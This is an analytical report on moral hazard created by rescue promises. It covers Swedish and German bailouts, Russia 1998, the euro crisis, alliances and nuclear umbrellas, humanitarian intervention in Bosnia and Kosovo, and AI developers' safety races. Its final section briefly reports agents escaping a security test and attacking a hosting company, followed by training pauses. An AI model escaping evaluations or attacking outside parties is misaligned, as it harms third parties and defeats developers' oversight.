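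*An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003) counted 1,697 municipal bailouts between 1974 and 1992. A municipality's own past bailouts raised its debt by 6 to 10 percent, and its neighbours' bailouts had roughly four times that effect. This supports Kornai's view that organisations learn from watching others. A backstop enforcer that rescued one careless state might make many others careless too. But neighbouring towns often share an economy, so a local slump could lead some to ask for help and others to borrow.

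German states raise little money through taxes that they control, so Rodden's account predicts that the federal government will find it hard to refuse them bailouts. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Bremen and Saarland were in an extreme budgetary emergency and that the rest of the federation had a duty to help. The federal government paid them about €15 billion between 1994 and 2004 to reduce their debts, yet Bremen owed more in 2004 than in 1994. Berlin, which owed around €60 billion, then asked for similar aid. In October 2006 the court refused because federal aid was a last resort and Berlin could still help itself.

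The 1992 ruling seems to have changed how investors priced state bonds. The court had judged whether a state was in an emergency partly by the share of its revenue that went on interest. Lenders should normally worry when that share rises, but Kirsten Heppke-Falk and Guntram Wolff reported in 2008 that, other things equal, investors accepted a lower premium from a German state when it rose, presumably because the state was closer to qualifying for a rescue. Alexander Fink and Thomas Stratmann's *Institutionalized Bailouts and Fiscal Policy* found higher debts and deficits in states that had more reason to expect federal help.

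Rising tax revenue helped move Berlin's budget into surplus the year after the court refused it a bailout. In 2009, however, Germany amended its constitution to ban most new state borrowing from 2020, and offered five financially weak states, including Berlin, a total of €800 million a year if they cut their deficits. Parliament loosened the ban on state borrowing in March 2025.

### Russia in 1998

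A government in financial trouble may hope for help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot borrow elsewhere. After the United States and the IMF arranged about $50 billion of support for Mexico in 1995, critics said that investors would lend to risky governments without worrying. Some traders called Russian bonds a "moral hazard play," on the theory that the West would not let a nuclear power collapse. In July 1998 the IMF and other lenders promised Russia $22.6 billion. A month later, after the IMF had paid out less than $5 billion, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying much of its debt. The IMF and the other lenders withheld the rest of the money.

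*How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?* (Dell'Ariccia, Schnabel and Zettelmeyer, 2006) used Russia's 1998 collapse to test whether investors had expected rescues. Investors who expect a rescue have little reason to distinguish a well-run government from a badly run one, so they charge both a similar premium. Once Russia's collapse had shown that a rescue might not come, the premiums should have moved further apart. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found strong evidence that they did, which is consistent with moral hazard among investors, at least before 1998. But the collapse may instead have taught investors how badly a government's finances could go wrong. That would also make them look harder at the differences between countries, even if they had never expected the IMF to protect them.

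Countries nearly always repay the IMF, so the world's taxpayers lose little on its loans, as Olivier Jeanne and Jeromin Zettelmeyer argued in 2001. If a loan lets foreign investors avoid losses, the borrowing country's own taxpayers eventually bear the cost. A government that borrows recklessly in the hope of such a loan is therefore risking mainly its own people's money.

### The euro area's written refusal

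The governments that created the euro tried to rule out bailouts in advance. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, says that no member state is liable for another's debts. Changing the treaty requires every member's agreement, so this no-bailout clause was about as firm a promise as governments can make. Yet investors behaved as if it did not matter. In the mid-2000s Greece paid less than half a percentage point more than Germany to borrow for ten years, although its debt was about as large as its annual output. Investors may have expected a rescue despite the clause, or they may not have thought that a euro country could default at all.

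In October 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Private lenders soon demanded interest rates that Greece could not pay, and in May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion. Refusing was harder than it had been for Congress in the 1840s, because French and German banks held many Greek bonds and investors were already turning against Portugal and Ireland. Supporters argued that a loan did not breach the no-bailout clause because Greece still owed its own debts. In 2012 the European Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning about the euro area's permanent rescue fund, provided that its loans came with strict conditions.

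The refusal therefore failed to protect other governments from having to help, but creditors still lost money. In March 2012 private investors gave up more than half the face value of about €200 billion of Greek bonds. Those whose bonds had matured in the meantime had already been repaid, largely out of the official loans.

The euro countries had also tried to limit one another's borrowing. Their rules threatened fines for governments that ran deficits above 3 percent of output. When France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers put the penalty procedure on hold in November 2003. In 2016 the authorities found Spain and Portugal at fault but set the fines at zero. Like the laboratory inspector's penalties, these fines should have been credible, but the ministers were judging colleagues who might one day judge them. A backstop enforcer would not have that reason for leniency, but false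 reports could still mislead it, as Greece's misled the euro countries.

### Residents who did not choose the debt

Refusing a bailout harms people who had no part in the borrowing, such as children and newcomers. During the Great Depression, more than 3,200 American local governments had defaulted on $2.4 billion by the end of 1935. The states and the federal government did not pay the bondholders, but they helped residents by taking over some local functions and setting up new programmes. Henning and Kessler report that the federal share of public spending rose from 30 percent in 1932 to 46 percent in 1940. The bondholders had to wait for local governments to recover, and most of the defaulted debt was paid off by 1940.

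Federal money still supports the states in recessions. In 2010, states used about three-quarters of their federal stimulus grants to help close their deficits. The US government can more easily keep refusing to bail out states because it gives them money before they fail. Henning and Kessler warn Europeans against copying the states' strict budget rules without also making someone responsible for stabilizing the economy.

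Rescuers can also attach conditions. When the District of Columbia ran out of money in the 1990s, Congress gave it funds but put its budget under a control board, which left the District with a surplus after four years. Its elected leaders lost control in exchange for the rescue, an outcome officials should want to avoid.

Sweden also attached conditions to its grants after the years that Pettersson-Lidbom studied. *Assist or desist?* (Dietrichson and Ellegård, 2015) compares 36 troubled municipalities, which received grants only after they had made efforts to improve their finances, with similar municipalities outside the programme. It concludes that the grants did not erode fiscal discipline. The earlier grants led municipalities to borrow more, which suggests that the terms of a rescue matter a great deal. However, by the time of the later grants Sweden had also passed a law requiring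 municipalities to balance their budgets, which may explain some of the difference.

Greece faced much harsher terms. Its lenders required cuts to pensions and public pay and sent officials to check on progress. Output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27 percent in 2013. By 2016 Greece was running a surplus before interest payments, so the conditions did produce restraint. But much of the hardship fell on pensioners and the unemployed, who had not misreported the deficit. A penalty aimed at ministers, like the dismissals that restrained German bankers, might work better and cause less suffering.

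Harsh bailout terms can also make governments too cautious. The IMF imposed strict conditions on Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. Afterwards many emerging economies built up large foreign currency reserves, partly to avoid ever having to ask the IMF for help again. Some of this was sensible insurance, but reserves earn little, and a government that holds far more than it needs has less to spend on roads and schools. In 2020 the euro area's rescue fund offered members up to €240 billion of cheap credit for the health costs of the pandemic, with few other conditions. No government applied, in part because voters associated the fund with what had happened to Greece.

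The IMF tried to avoid this reluctance in 2009 by creating the Flexible Credit Line, which gives countries with sound policies access to large loans and sets no further conditions when they borrow. Mexico, Poland and Colombia signed up that year. This guarantee rewards care, because a government must have sound policies before it can qualify. But the countries most likely to need a rescue do not qualify, and the IMF must still decide what to do when one of them cannot pay.

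## Military alliances and humanitarian intervention

Governments also look to stronger governments for military protection. A protector resembles a backstop enforcer more closely than a lender does, because it promises to stop a disaster by force instead of paying for one afterwards. Many states have lived under such promises for decades, so political scientists have tested whether protection makes them bolder. A related dispute is whether minorities sometimes rebel because they hope foreign troops will save them from their own government.

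### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears among members of a military alliance. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when an attack comes, and the other is entrapment, in which an ally drags its partner into a war the partner would rather avoid. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. If the United States promised to defend Taiwan unconditionally, Taiwan would worry less about abandonment, but the United States would have more reason to fear that a Taiwanese government might declare independence and start a war with China. American governments have instead kept their intentions vague for decades, which gives Taiwan a reason to be careful but also gives China some hope that nobody would intervene.

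Entrapment requires both that an ally start a war and that its protector join unwillingly, as Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) point out in *Ally provocateur*. A protector can always break its word, so it will join only if refusing would be worse, perhaps because the alliance would collapse or the ally would change sides. The protector's problem is the same as the government's in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. When the protector signs the treaty, it intends to fight only some of its ally's wars, but once the others break out, it is better off fighting those too.

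Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argues that American protection produces both free riders and "reckless drivers." Free riders spend too little on their own defence. *Burden-Sharing Requires American Restraint*, an article in The American Conservative, quotes him as writing that allies plan their forces "in the face of extravagant United States promises to defend them." Reckless drivers challenge stronger neighbours because they expect Washington to save them. Posen's examples, in a 2013 essay, include Chen Shui-bian, the president of Taiwan from 2000 to 2008, who kept hinting at independence, and Georgia, which fought Russia over South Ossetia in August 2008. The United States had no defence treaty with Georgia and did not fight for it. If Posen is right about Georgia's motives, its government overestimated how far Washington would go to protect it.

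The evidence for free riding is fairly good. In 2014 only three members of the American-led NATO alliance met its guideline of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. After Russia invaded Ukraine and several American presidents complained about low spending, NATO projected that every member with armed forces would meet the guideline in 2025. The bigger threat from Russia would have raised spending whatever the American guarantee, so American pressure can't explain the whole increase.

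Abandonment is the more pressing worry in Europe today. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that the 2026 American defence strategy still offers NATO nuclear protection but expects the allies to take the main responsibility for conventional defence. The article argues that the American threat to annex Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark, has also damaged the guarantee's credibility.

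### Conditional and unconditional promises

Brett Benson sorts alliances by what the protector has promised. In a conditional alliance, members must help only if an outsider attacks one of them. In an unconditional alliance, a member may strike first and still call for help. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats. In 74 of them, members promised to defend an ally no matter what, and in 139 they promised to do so only if an outsider started the conflict.

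A conditional promise, which covers only wars that other states start, should cause less moral hazard because the ally would still bear the whole loss in a war it started. The political scientists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, whose model Benson and colleagues describe, conclude that a protector must convince the adversary that it will fight if the adversary attacks, and convince the ally that it won't fight otherwise.

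Governments may still promise unconditional support because they think an ally in immediate danger needs the freedom to strike first, or because they do not realise that the ally wants to change the borders. They may also share its aims closely enough to accept the risk.

An ally's belief about when it will get help can matter more than the written condition. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a treaty in 1879 that obliged each to help the other if Russia attacked, and Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, made clear that it did not cover Austrian adventures in the Balkans. The treaty still had the same terms in July 1914, but his successors promised Austria-Hungary support in whatever it decided to do about Serbia. About three weeks later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and the First World War followed.

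The United States took more care with South Korea. After the Korean War ended in 1953, President Syngman Rhee still wanted to conquer the North. The United States signed a defence treaty with him, but the Senate recorded its understanding that the treaty applied only to an outside attack. An American general also kept command of the South Korean army, so Rhee could not easily have started a war even if he had misread the treaty.

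An ally's boldness can help prevent war. In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) accept that allies take more risks because they don't bear all the losses from war. But they show in a formal model that this can deter aggressors, who may leave a state alone if outside help has made it more willing to fight back. A protector that removed all of its ally's boldness might have to deter aggressors by itself.

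### Do protected states start more conflicts?

Brett Ashley Leeds published a standard test of deterrence by alliance in 2003. She used a database of treaty terms to study how often one state in a pair started a militarized dispute with the other, meaning a threat, display or use of force, between 1816 and 1944. The chance of a dispute fell by about a quarter when the possible target had allies committed to defending it. It rose when the possible attacker had allies who had promised to join an attack or stay neutral.

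Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers disputed the deterrent effect, contending that defensive alliances provoke conflict. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyzes the data from both camps and suggests that alliances provoke only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do.

Leeds's test concerned the attacker, but in 2011 Jesse Johnson and Leeds also examined the protected state, where moral hazard would arise, and found no sign that defensive alliances made it start more disputes. Benson and colleagues thought this was because Johnson and Leeds had grouped conditional and unconditional promises together. They therefore separated the two and studied pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 that were close neighbours or included a major power. This gave them 188,326 yearly observations of one state that might start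 a dispute with another. They also noted whether the possible initiator was revisionist, meaning that it had publicly demanded a change from the other state, for example in its territory or policy.

Revisionist states with an unconditional promise of protection started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69 percent), compared with 49 percent without such a promise. Among states that wanted no change, the rate was 0.2 percent with the promise and 0.3 percent without it. Protection seems to have emboldened only states that already wanted change.

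Benson and colleagues then controlled for democracy, borders, relative power and shared interests. They call the resulting effect "dramatic," but their predicted chances that a revisionist state starts a dispute hardly differ: 32.1 percent with no alliance, 32.5 percent with an unconditional promise and 32.2 percent with a conditional one. These figures seem to understate the effect. They match the sum of effects calculated for an average pair of states, whose yearly chance of a dispute is only 0.3 percent, and any effect on so small a chance is tiny. Applying the model's coefficients to a state that starts at 32 percent gives a chance of about 47 percent with an unconditional promise and 35 percent with a conditional one.

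The estimated effect is therefore large, but there are reasons to doubt it. It depends on only 159 observations. Half the observations of revisionist states are from years when the state started a dispute, so the coders may often have learned of its demands from the dispute itself. Protectors may also make unconditional promises to allies that are already close to war, in which case the approaching war led to the promise rather than the reverse.

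### How often allies drew in the United States

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, studied how often alliances had led the United States into conflicts it would otherwise have avoided. He examined every American military conflict since 1948, when the country was beginning to sign peacetime alliances. In more than sixty years, with over 60 formal allies, he found only five possible cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those cases, he found that the United States had other important motives. He also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States held an ally back or failed to honour a commitment.

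Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, questioned how Beckley counted cases of entanglement. The five cases made up 18 of the 188 militarized disputes in his data, and he examined only those 18 closely. He counted an alliance as entangling only if it led the United States to act against its national interest. But leaders may come to regard their reputation among allies as a national interest, as some American officials did over Vietnam. Lind cited similar reasoning about Korea in 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, neither of which is on Beckley's list. She also noted that wars American allies fought and the United States avoided would support Beckley, but his data cannot include them.

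Later work has not settled the dispute. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reviewed the research and concluded that entanglement contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two Taiwan Strait conflicts, but was not the only cause of any of them.

Beckley's low count of American entanglements is weak evidence about whether allies behave recklessly, because he measured what the protector did, and his data omit a reckless ally's war if the United States stayed out of it. His study suggests that a protector can keep considerable freedom to refuse, and he lists ways American governments did so, such as writing loopholes into treaties and keeping many allies with conflicting demands. A backstop enforcer would have less freedom, since it could not decline to stop a catastrophe merely because a state it protects had caused it.

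### The nuclear umbrella

The strongest guarantee one state can give another is a nuclear umbrella, a promise to defend a state without nuclear weapons by using the protector's own if necessary. Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, tested its effect with data on crises from 1950 to 2000. They found no evidence that states under an umbrella were more likely to end up at war or in lower-level violence by both sides. However, opponents offered these states more concessions, apparently to avoid a damaging fight.

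A guarantee can change who gets what without causing a war. Suppose an ally and its neighbour both claim land worth £100 million, and war would cost each of them £10 million. Alone, the ally would have a 40 percent chance of winning, so war is worth £30 million to it and £50 million to its neighbour. Any deal that gives the ally between £30 million and £50 million suits both better than fighting. With a protector, the ally's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, and the deals that suit both now give it between £60 million and £80 million. The ally gains about £30 million without a war.

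War can follow if the neighbour and the ally disagree about whether the protector will come. A neighbour that expects the protector to stay away will give up no more than £50 million, while the ally holds out for £60 million. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* describes the broader tradeoff, in which defensive alliances help states avoid some disputes but may make those that break out more severe. This assumes that only the challenger doubts that the protector will come, since an ally with the same doubts would ask for less.

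In a later talk, *The Patron's Dilemma*, Mehta (2023) argued that the features that make a nuclear umbrella deter attack also raise the risk of moral hazard, and that reducing this risk means making the ally less certain of the promise. The territory example suggests that this could be dangerous. A vague promise is safe if the ally and its opponent make the same guess about whether the patron will act, but it leaves more room for the ally to expect help while its opponent doubts that help will come.

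Some people protected by a nuclear guarantee fear the guarantor. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a credible guarantee can lead protected states to distance themselves from the guarantor or build up their own forces, including nuclear ones. In a survey experiment published in 2020, Lauren Sukin found that South Koreans became more likely to favour a South Korean bomb when the American guarantee seemed more credible, perhaps because they feared that the United States would use nuclear weapons on the peninsula. If so, fear of an enforcer can increase support for a rival arsenal instead of producing restraint.

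### Small wars under a nuclear ceiling

If two enemies both have nuclear weapons, each has an overwhelming reason not to let a war escalate. Snyder pointed out in 1965 that this may make small wars safer to start. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level permits instability below it. No third party prevents escalation here, but both sides know that the threat of mutual destruction makes it unlikely.

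The usual example is Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Yusuf notes in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* that the two countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were fighting there within a year. Pakistani soldiers had occupied high ground near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides the region. India drove them back without sending its army across the line. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) refers to a debate between S. Paul Kapur and Šumit Ganguly over whether the tests prompted the war or the war happened in spite of them. The two countries had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, which favours Ganguly's view that the weapons did not cause the quarrel. Kapur's view that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan fits the finding of Benson and colleagues, since Pakistan was the weaker state and the one that wanted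 to change the border. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days and then stopped.

Robert Rauchhaus tested the paradox statistically in 2009 by comparing pairs of states over more than a century. When both states had nuclear weapons, war between them was far less likely but lower-level clashes were more likely, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this result in 2015. They noted that earlier estimates implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Estimates that extreme usually arise when an event never happened in one of the groups being compared, and there have been very few pairs of nuclear rivals. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the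 likelihood of war or of lower-level clashes.

Some writers expect the opposite of the paradox. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025), from a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious about any step that might escalate, so conventional war between nuclear states becomes less attractive too. Whether this happens depends largely on how confident leaders are that a border clash won't get out of hand, since the more confident they are, the less reason they have to avoid one.

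A backstop enforcer would put a firmer limit on how far a war can escalate, which can make starting one worthwhile. Suppose that a state could gain £10 billion by seizing a strip of its neighbour's land, that the fighting would cost it £6 billion, and that there is a 1 percent chance of escalation to a nuclear war that would cost it £1,000 billion. Its expected cost is £16 billion, so it does not attack. If an enforcer stops nine in ten such escalations, the expected cost drops to £7 billion and the state attacks. The neighbour loses its land, and the enforcer does nothing about it because the loss is not a catastrophe. The chance of nuclear war also rises, from zero without an attack to one in a thousand for each attack. To deter the attack, the enforcer would have to charge the state more than £333 billion for each escalation it stopped.

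An enforcer with a high threshold for intervening leaves harms below that threshold unchecked, and the people who suffer them may be worse off than before the enforcer existed. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would change his view of whether to intervene. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. Obama prepared air strikes, then called them off when Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. The government kept bombing and shelling its cities with ordinary explosives, which killed far more people than the gas had. Obama's warning gave it no reason to stop, though it might have done the same without the warning.

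### Hope of rescue in Bosnia and Kosovo

Syria's rebels, like many others, hoped for humanitarian intervention, in which outsiders use force to protect people from mass killing, usually by their own government. At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments accepted a "responsibility to protect" populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They had already intervened in several wars for broadly that purpose. The political scientist Alan Kuperman thought the practice was causing some of the killing it was meant to prevent.

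Kuperman argues that governments usually massacre a minority in response to an armed rebellion, so a minority too weak to defend itself normally avoids rebelling. If its leaders expect foreign troops to rescue them, they may rebel anyway. The government retaliates, and help comes late or not at all. Kuperman calls this the moral hazard of humanitarian intervention, and in a 2008 article he applied it to Bosnia and Kosovo, drawing on interviews with people who had led the two movements.

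In early 1992 Bosnia's Muslim leaders pursued independence from Yugoslavia even though Bosnian Serbs opposed it and had far more weapons. Kuperman believes they expected international recognition to bring military protection. About 100,000 people died in the war that followed, and NATO did not use heavy force until the late summer of 1995. But staying in Yugoslavia was also dangerous. If Bosnia had stayed after Slovenia and Croatia left, Serbia would have dominated it, and the Yugoslav army had already helped destroy Croatian towns in 1991. The Muslim leaders might therefore have chosen independence even without expecting a rescue.

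Kosovo supports Kuperman's argument more strongly. The province's Albanian majority resisted Serbian rule without violence for most of the 1990s. Then the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a small guerrilla force, began to attack Serbian police. Hashim Thaçi, one of its leaders, later told the BBC that the KLA had known its attacks would bring retaliation against civilians. In October 1998 NATO threatened Serbia with air strikes, Serbia withdrew some of its forces, and KLA fighters moved into the areas those forces had left. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia. During the 78-day campaign, Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of the province.

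### How intervention can raise or lower atrocities

The prospect of intervention also gives a government a reason to spare civilians, so Kuperman's argument holds only if it emboldens rebels more than it restrains the government. Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus's *The Road to Hell?* (2013) combines the two effects in a formal model. Expected intervention gives the government more to lose by committing atrocities, but it also raises what rebels can hope to gain by fighting, so the level of atrocities can go up or down.

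The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 quarrels between a government and a minority.

| What the two sides expect | Quarrels that become rebellions | Rebellions that end in massacre | Massacres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither expects a rescue | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| Both expect one, and rebels are a little bolder | 15% | 30% | 45 |
| Both expect one, and rebels are much bolder | 30% | 30% | 90 |
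| Only the rebels expect one | 30% | 60% | 180 |

If the prospect of rescue halves the share of rebellions that end in massacre, intervention reduces the total number of massacres as long as the number of rebellions less than doubles. The table leaves out deaths in ordinary fighting, which rise with the number of rebellions. The worst outcome by far comes when the rebels believe in the rescue and the government does not, which is roughly what Kuperman thinks happened in Bosnia. A protector that talks about intervention but seldom carries it out may therefore do more harm than one that keeps quiet.

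### The dispute over Kosovo

Kuperman's critics doubt that the Kosovo rebellion began because the rebels hoped for rescue. In 1989 Serbia took away most of the province's self-government, and afterwards thousands of Albanians lost their jobs. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush warned Serbia that the United States was prepared to use force if Serbia caused a conflict in Kosovo. If a promise of protection were enough to start a rebellion, one should have followed soon, but the KLA did not begin a sustained campaign until several years later.

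Other events fit the timing better. In 1995 the Dayton agreement ended the war in Bosnia but left out Kosovo, and many Albanians concluded that peaceful resistance had gained them nothing. In 1997 the government of neighbouring Albania collapsed and looters emptied its armouries, so the KLA could buy rifles cheaply. In March 1998 Serbian forces attacked the family compound of Adem Jashari, a KLA commander, and killed more than fifty people, including women and children. Many recruits then joined the KLA. These events can explain its growth without any hope of rescue, though Dayton may also have taught Albanians that outsiders pay attention to those who fight.

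R. Harrison Wagner warned in *The Hazards of Thinking about Moral Hazard* (2005) against borrowing the idea from insurance, because a government, unlike a fire, can bargain with the people it threatens, such as a minority. In the territory example above, the protected ally got better terms without a war. By the same reasoning, Serbia could have responded to the threat of intervention by restoring Kosovo's self-government, so a full account of the war has to explain why it sent in the police instead.

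Arman Grigoryan, in a 2010 article on conflicts between states and minorities, also examined the government's behavior. A government that expects outsiders to protect a minority may crack down before the protectors arrive. It may also refuse a small concession because it fears that a protected minority would demand a larger one later. In both cases, violence grows after a promise of protection even though the minority has done nothing reckless.

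In 2012, Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams raised the broader objection that wars and massacres had become less common since the early 1990s, even as the idea of a responsibility to protect spread. If the growing readiness to intervene had encouraged rebellion, both should have become more common. The trend since then also fits Kuperman's argument poorly. Enthusiasm for intervention faded after NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya, yet the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Neither trend is strong evidence, because the end of the Cold War, the Syrian war and other events changed the number of conflicts for reasons unrelated to hopes of rescue.

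Moral hazard probably explains the later stages of the Kosovo war better than its start. Repression and cheap rifles can account for a small guerrilla force in 1997, but they don't so easily explain why it kept provoking a much stronger army after October 1998, when NATO was visibly preparing to bomb its enemy. In a 1998 formal model by Dane Rowlands and David Carment, as Benson and colleagues summarize it, intervention in an ongoing conflict likewise leads the protected side to fight harder instead of settling.

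### When protection emboldens

States and movements that took risks under protection generally wanted something they did not have. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, Pakistan wanted Kashmir and the KLA wanted independence. Most of America's allies were content with their borders, so American protection gave them little reason to take risks. Similarly, insured American banks expanded fastest in the counties where crop prices had risen most.

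The protector's control over its ally also seems to have mattered. The United States could restrain Rhee because it commanded his army, while NATO had little control over the KLA, a guerrilla force it had never promised to help. NATO had no agreement with the KLA, so it could not use a treaty to spell out its conditions in advance.

Even a clear condition would have been hard to apply in Kosovo. In an alliance, the protector acts when an army crosses a border, and outsiders can usually see who crossed it. In Kosovo, the protector acted because a government was killing civilians, and the KLA could make such killing more likely by attacking the police. Kuperman proposes that outsiders should refuse to help rebels unless a government's response is grossly disproportionate, and should reward movements that stay peaceful. This applies Benson's conditional promise to civil war, but outsiders would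 have to judge, during the war, how much violence a rebellion justifies. A rebel group that could provoke a grossly disproportionate response would still be rescued.

NATO's intervention in Kosovo also gave the KLA much of what it wanted. Serbian forces left the province in June 1999, and Kosovo declared independence in 2008. An intervention that ended the killing but left Kosovo's status to later negotiation on equal terms would have protected the same civilians while offering the rebels less. NATO was in a poor position to do that because it had fought on one side of the war, but a backstop enforcer powerful enough to disarm both sides could avoid giving either one a victory.

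## AI developers, liability limits and government backstops

No government has promised to save AI companies from the consequences of a catastrophe, but any government would have to respond to one. Some insurers and researchers want to settle the terms of that response in advance. Whether a promise would make developers take more risk depends on how much risk competition already pushes them to take and how much of a disaster's cost they would have to pay.

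### Competition and safety breakthroughs

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which researchers find an inexpensive way to make many AI systems act as people intend, and every developer learns of it. Several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competition can cause this. A developer can use the breakthrough to offer the same performance at lower risk, or better performance at the same risk. If its rival chooses better performance, a developer that chooses lower risk falls behind.

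Competition can erase the whole gain from safety work. Suppose two firms compete for one prize, which is worthless after a disaster. If their systems have capabilities C1 and C2, the first firm wins with probability C1/(C1 + C2), and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−(C1 + C2)/S), where S measures safety work as it did in Trammell's model of a single laboratory. When each firm chooses its best response to the other, each builds a system with capability S/2. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 37 percent, however large S is. A firm with no rival could win the prize with a very weak system and run almost no risk, so in this example all the danger comes from rivalry.

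As in Trammell's model, the safety gain returns when capability has a ceiling. If capability above 5 is too expensive for anyone to build, both firms reach that limit once S passes 10. The chance of avoiding disaster then rises to 61 percent when S is 20 and 90 percent when S is 100. Modeling Cooperation calls the limit the performance boundary and concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies below it can respond by increasing capability, so only the largest improvements are certain to make them safer. The model does not include the possible effect of safety research in moving the boundary outwards.

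A backstop enforcer would act like extra safety work, so in the example it would leave the chance of disaster unchanged unless the firms were near the boundary.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or even reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. A lagging state that is not very hostile to the leader, or not very capable, avoids risky technology until it catches up, while a highly hostile state that is only a little behind cuts corners to gamble for the lead. Similarly, in the two-firm example, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 72 percent instead of 37 if the loser received half as much as the winner.

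Fear of a shared disaster can stop AI developers from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. If the model is right, a reliable enforcer could lower the risk enough to restart a race that fear had stopped.

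Competition can increase spending on AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which the businesses that build on an AI system bear some costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's spending on safety. But this incentive covers only harms that customers notice and pay for, so it gives a provider little reason to prevent a pandemic that would mostly kill people who are not its customers.

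### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to risk when they have a rival. They recruited 338 people online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared it.

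A winner, or a player who tied, might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Two players who always chose safe in a nine-round race would each finish with 59 units. With the 60 percent cap, two who always chose unsafe would average about 27. But one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose safe, with a 7 percent risk of losing everything under the same cap.

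Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. Players chose unsafe development no less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. A player whose rival had just chosen unsafe development had nearly twice the odds of choosing it next, other things equal. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These exploratory results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

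Lowering the cap from 90 to 60 percent, which is like adding a guarantee that removes a third of the danger, did not make players bolder. Many already chose unsafe development often, so they had less room to respond. The typical rate of unsafe choices differed more in the races with the 10 percent cap, which suggests that a large enough guarantee might matter, but the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for what happened in earlier rounds. The experiment also could not show moral hazard, because nobody outside the race bore any of the losses.

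### Do developers hold back now?

By the autumn of 2026, it was harder to object to Trammell's model on the grounds that AI developers show no restraint for added safety to loosen. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, had been on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

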